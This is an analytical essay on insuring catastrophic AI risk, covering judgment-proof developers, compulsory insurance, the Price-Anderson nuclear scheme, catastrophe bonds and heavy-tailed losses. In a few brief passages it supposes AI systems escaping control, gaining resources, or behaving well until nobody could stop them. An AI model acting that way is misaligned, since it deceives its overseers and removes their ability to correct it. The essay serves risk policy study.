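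Suppose an AI developer spends x a year on safety, which leaves a yearly chance p(x) of a disaster that costs L. Society would want the developer to minimise:

x + p(x) × L

But if the developer has assets of only A, it will minimise:

x + p(x) × A

Suppose the disaster would cost $10 trillion and the developer has $100 billion. Suppose also that doubling safety spending halves the probability of disaster, with p(x), the probability when the developer spends x a year, equal to $10 million divided by x. The best amount for society is $10 billion a year, which leaves a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, but the developer does best for itself by spending $1 billion, which leaves a 1-in-100 chance.

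Those figures assume strict liability, under which the developer pays for harm whatever precautions it took. Under a negligence rule, a developer that meets the required standard of care owes nothing, so it has a stronger reason to meet it. Shavell found that this can lead a firm to take the right level of care even if it couldn't pay for all the harm. In this example it wouldn't, because meeting the standard would cost the developer $10 billion a year, while ignoring it would cost $2 billion ($1 billion for safety and $1 billion in expected damages). Meeting the standard would become cheaper only once the developer's assets reached $2.5 trillion.

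Whether real AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Insurers that specialise in AI put the largest companies' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. The article adds that these companies could pay many of their liabilities themselves. However, much of an AI company's wealth is the value investors place on its future, and that value would probably collapse if the company caused a disaster, when victims would need the money.

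Such firms also have little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for liability they would otherwise escape.

### Making developers buy insurance

One remedy is compulsory insurance, which Trout (2024) proposes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable up to a cap, and victims could sue nobody else. Trout argues that the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and that a yearly premium would also help correct this overconfidence because it is harder to ignore than the remote prospect of a lawsuit.

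Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful their clients are, and to weaken it when they can't. An insurer can check fairly easily that an AI developer has installed a monitoring system, but it is harder to check whether staff take the alarms seriously.

The size of the cap is another difficulty. Trout suggests that raising it much above $200 billion would mainly make developers do less, not take more care, because spending on protection against very rare disasters probably responds little to extra liability. In the example above, a $200 billion liability would raise safety spending from $1 billion to only $1.4 billion, but a higher cap would keep increasing that spending. There is little evidence about which is more accurate. If Trout is right about how developers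 respond, the cap does little harm, but if the example is closer to the truth, the cap leaves most of the problem in place.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks and only from a few major developers. A single specialised insurer would provide the cover, ideally a mutual that the developers own together. Trout would bar each developer from using an insurer it owns alone, since it would then be promising to pay itself. Trout works for AIUC, which could benefit from such a law, though the company did not fund the article.

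### The nuclear scheme, layer by layer

Many of these proposals draw on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what American nuclear companies owe after an accident and arranges the funding in advance. Reactor owners take on all the liability for harm to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they must give up most of their legal defences. Ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so people living near a plant depend on the scheme for compensation.

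The table's figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | A pool of insurers | $500 million per site | $0.5 billion |
| Industry pool | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion | $15.5 billion |
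| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $0.75 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Anything above | Congress decides | No set amount | – |

The private layer is cheap. In 2025, a site with one reactor paid an average of $1.1 million for its $500 million of cover. At that price, before expenses and smaller claims, the insurers would break even if each site had a $500 million accident about once every 450 years.

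Owners pay nothing into the industry pool until an accident costs more than the private cover. They then share the excess equally, regardless of who caused the accident. Each owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years, and victims of a large accident might have to wait for compensation.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the government as the third layer of the scheme, which overstates what the law promises. Once the industry's money runs out, the act commits Congress only to deciding whether more relief is needed, and it doesn't say where the money would come from. The Paris Convention, an international agreement on nuclear liability, makes a firmer commitment, though to a much smaller total. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), it provides for at least €700 million from private insurance, €500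 million at national level and €300 million from the member states together.

No American accident has yet exhausted the private layer. That layer paid about $71 million for the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American scheme would pay up to $47.8 billion for a similar accident involving three reactors.

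Critics call the act a subsidy, because it lets the industry avoid the full cost of its worst accidents and makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is. The subsidy could be worth more than the insurance that sites buy. Assume for illustration that a Fukushima-sized accident has a 1-in-10,000 chance per site each year. The $42 billion that the scheme wouldn't pay is then an expected loss of $4.2 million a year per site, almost three times the average site's insurance premium of $1.5 million.

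The best reply is that much of this gap would exist anyway, since a bankrupt utility can't pay either, and that the industry pool raises more than most single owners could. This is a good defence of the scheme as a way to compensate victims, but a weaker defence of its effect on safety. Trout (2024) notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the fees the government charged for its own nuclear guarantee depended only on a plant's maximum power, so an operator couldn't lower them by running the plant more carefully.

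### Calls for an American backstop for AI

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wants Congress to prepare something similar for AI. Its paper *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes federal money that would pay out only after private insurance and an industry pool, so that insurers and developers still lose money in a disaster. CSIS recommends collecting data on AI incidents first, because Congress would need it to set a sensible size for the guarantee. The paper also recommends licensed bodies to check AI systems, an idea developed by Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the research.

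CSIS also wants the law to define in advance which model failures count, how large the combined losses must be and which official certifies them. Without those definitions, it expects years of lawsuits like the one over whether the war exclusion applied to NotPetya. It prefers the nuclear model to the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government helps pay for losses from very large attacks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the terrorism scheme a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it has made policyholders less careful.

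Not everyone thinks a backstop is necessary. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", since existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will grow. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing, but a free guarantee could make developers less careful even if it never paid out. Abraham and Sharkey's optimism is also easier to accept for chatbot errors than for a trillion-dollar disaster.

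The industry pool would be the hardest part to copy. To raise $15 billion, five large AI developers would each have to contribute $3 billion, possibly just after an AI disaster had cut the value of all five. Friedman (2025) nevertheless argues that AI firms should be collectively liable for catastrophes, partly so that they watch one another. Peer monitoring has a promising precedent in the nuclear industry, which set up its own inspection body after Three Mile Island. That body once helped force out two of a utility's top executives by telling the utility's board and the regulator about warnings the two had ignored.

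But most utilities then served separate regions and lost little by sharing what they knew. AI developers compete for the same customers, so they would have reason to hide their best methods from inspectors and perhaps to exaggerate their rivals' faults.

If the government does offer a guarantee, it has to decide what to charge. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes a fee for each large training run, set by surveying experts on how likely various disasters are. Nobody can check their answers, so the survey would reward answers that turn out to be more common than the experts predicted. For example, if 30% of them put a risk above 1% when the group expected only 15% to do so, that answer would score well. Under certain assumptions, experts do best by answering honestly, though they could still all make the same mistake.

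### Punitive damages and catastrophe bonds

A different approach is to charge developers before a catastrophe, while they can still pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes doing this through punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. The proposal has serious problems, though. Trout objects that American courts might find such damages unconstitutional, and that some kinds of catastrophe may have no smaller versions to sue over. Developers might also respond by investing in legal defense instead of safety.

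Catastrophe bonds raise the money in advance from investors. Suppose investors put $100 million into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets, and an AI developer pays them interest each year. If a disaster meets the bond's definition, the $100 million goes towards the losses. Otherwise, the investors get their money back when the bond ends.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) estimates what this would cost. It assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that on top because the risk is so uncertain, so a developer would pay 10% to 14% of the cover each year. Five developers paying $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement. The article suggests the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

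The bond also needs a trigger. A court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining more than a set amount of resources, would be quick, but someone has to choose an event that reliably signals a catastrophe. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses avoids arguments about blame, but makes careful developers share the cost of losses caused by careless ones.

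Cyber insurance shows how slowly such a market can grow. Pain (2024), in *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets*, counted $800 million of cyber catastrophe bonds, less than 1.7% of all catastrophe bonds, which implies a total market of around $50 billion. Investors wanted higher returns on cyber bonds than on natural disaster bonds, and they worried that a major attack would also hurt their other investments. A major AI disaster would probably also hurt investors who own technology shares.

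AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought AI bonds at plausible prices, the danger was probably greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But it might only mean that investors didn't understand the product. The price would also reveal almost nothing about the risk of extinction, because investors who would be dead either way lose nothing extra by holding the bond. They have no reason to demand more interest for that risk, however likely they think extinction is.

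### Harms that never become a claim

An insurance claim requires a living claimant, a provable loss and a court to hear the case. Human extinction would leave none of these. Trout acknowledges that even governments are judgment-proof against existential risks, so a public backstop could not cover them either.

Insurance could not cover some catastrophes far less severe than human extinction. If courts stopped working and money lost its value, even a fully funded $500 billion policy would be of no use to the survivors. An insurer also keeps most of its capital in bonds and shares, which are worth something only if governments and companies survive.

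Other harms would produce no claims even though the courts would stay open. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. If AI systems took over those roles, these institutions would have less reason to serve people, even if no system ever rebelled. Some oil-rich states offer a partial comparison, since a government funded by oil has less need for its citizens' consent.

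An insurer would have trouble identifying the loss if humanity's bargaining power gradually declined. The decline would have no date, and each step would be a voluntary decision that probably benefited whoever made it, such as a firm replacing its accountants or a ministry letting an AI system draft its budget. Nobody could sue over the decline itself. Insurers' results might even improve, because machines that drove and diagnosed better than people would cause fewer claims.

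This outcome is far from certain. People would still own companies and vote, and they could use AI to defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the institutions protecting property and votes would also come to depend less on people. There is little direct evidence for either view, and insurers will not find it in claims data.

Damage to politics and public knowledge is similar. When Google's AI falsely said that a solar company faced a lawsuit, the company could sue for its lost sales. But if millions of AI-written stories left voters unsure which election results to believe, no particular person would have suffered the loss, and American federal courts generally won't hear a complaint about an injury that the whole public shares. Even if the confusion cost 200 million people $50 each, or $10 billion in total, hardly anyone would go to court over $50.

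### How ordinary insurance rules cut off the tail

An insurer's calculations can leave out most of a disaster's expected cost, even when the disaster would lead to claims. Suppose that each year for 20 years, a developer has a 1-in-500 chance of causing a $200 billion disaster.

| What the calculation includes | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| All the damage over 20 years | $8 billion |
| Damage in the next 12 months | $400 million |
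| The insurer's share, with a $300 million policy limit | $600,000 |
| Effect on capital under a 1-in-200-year standard | None |

Most policies last a year, so the insurer can raise the price or add an exclusion at renewal. This protects the insurer from a growing risk. It also means neither party has to consider whether a system built in 2026 makes a disaster in 2040 more likely.

The limit then removes everything above $300 million, which is the most that OpenAI has reportedly arranged for emerging AI risks. If this risk is considered alone, the capital standard removes the rest, because a 1-in-500-year loss lies beyond the 1-in-200-year point. But the standard applies to all of an insurer's risks together. Three unrelated risks like this have a 0.6% chance of producing at least one disaster in a year. That is above the standard's 0.5% threshold, so together they are enough to raise the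 1-in-200-year loss, though the limit keeps the increase to $300 million.

Each rule makes sense for a company that has to stay solvent, but together they cut its exposure from $8 billion to $600,000 without making anyone safer.

### When an expected loss has no upper limit

Very large losses matter because they can dominate the average loss even when they are very unlikely. For example, an AI disaster costing $1 billion with a 1-in-100 chance each year would add $10 million to the expected annual loss. The amount that larger disasters add depends on how much rarer they become with each tenfold increase in cost.

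| Cost of the disaster | 20 times rarer at each step | 10 times rarer | 5 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $10 billion | $5 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| $100 billion | $2.5 million | $10 million | $40 million |
| $1 trillion | $1.25 million | $10 million | $80 million |
| Total if the steps never end | $20 million | No limit | No limit |

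In the last two columns, the expected loss keeps growing as larger disasters are included. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed.

The world's wealth is finite, so an expected loss in dollars can't be infinite. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman made a subtler argument about the harm that losses from climate change do to people. Losing a dollar hurts more when people are poorer, and in a common economic formula the harm grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero. Weitzman also showed that someone estimating the climate's variability from only a few observations should give extreme outcomes more weight than a bell curve would. Together, these points can make the expected harm infinite, in which case society should in theory give up almost anything to reduce the risk slightly.

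William Nordhaus, another climate economist, gave the main reply in 2011. He argued that the result depends on treating the worst outcome as infinitely bad. People don't behave as if it were, since they accept a tiny risk of death for a small benefit whenever they cross a road to buy a coffee. Putting a finite value on the worst outcome makes the total finite too.

That removes the infinite total, but the practical difficulty remains. If the table stops at disasters costing $1,000 trillion, which is more than most estimates of the world's wealth, the three totals are about $20 million, $70 million and $1.27 billion. The largest is more than 60 times the smallest, even though all three columns start with the same chance of a $1 billion disaster.

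An insurer hardly needs to know which column is right, because with a $50 million policy limit, its expected claims in the three cases would be about $526,000, $556,000 and $625,000.

### What the insurers' reports are for

Insurers can reasonably leave extinction out of their emerging-risk reports. These reports help people decide which policies to sell, at what price and with how much reinsurance. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or collect claims, so it has no bearing on those decisions. Insurers also have no special knowledge of how AI systems might escape control, so any return period they gave for human extinction would deserve little trust.

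Insurers' work on smaller AI failures may still help with larger ones. If a faulty model led to claims from 200 accountancy firms, the insurer would learn how quickly the provider could withdraw the model, whether the firms could work without it and how many other clients unknowingly relied on it. Governments would need the same information in a much worse emergency. This won't help with every danger, since a system that behaved well until nobody could stop it might cause no small claims beforehand. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes a reasonable case that, although no institution can insure against extinction, covering the risks that tend to accompany it may help control those risks.

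Three Mile Island is the best example of a modest insurance claim that revealed a larger risk. Private insurers had $140 million available and paid about half of it. Even so, the accident led the nuclear industry to start inspecting its own plants and the NRC to require insurance for cleaning up a damaged reactor. That coverage must now be at least $1.06 billion per site.
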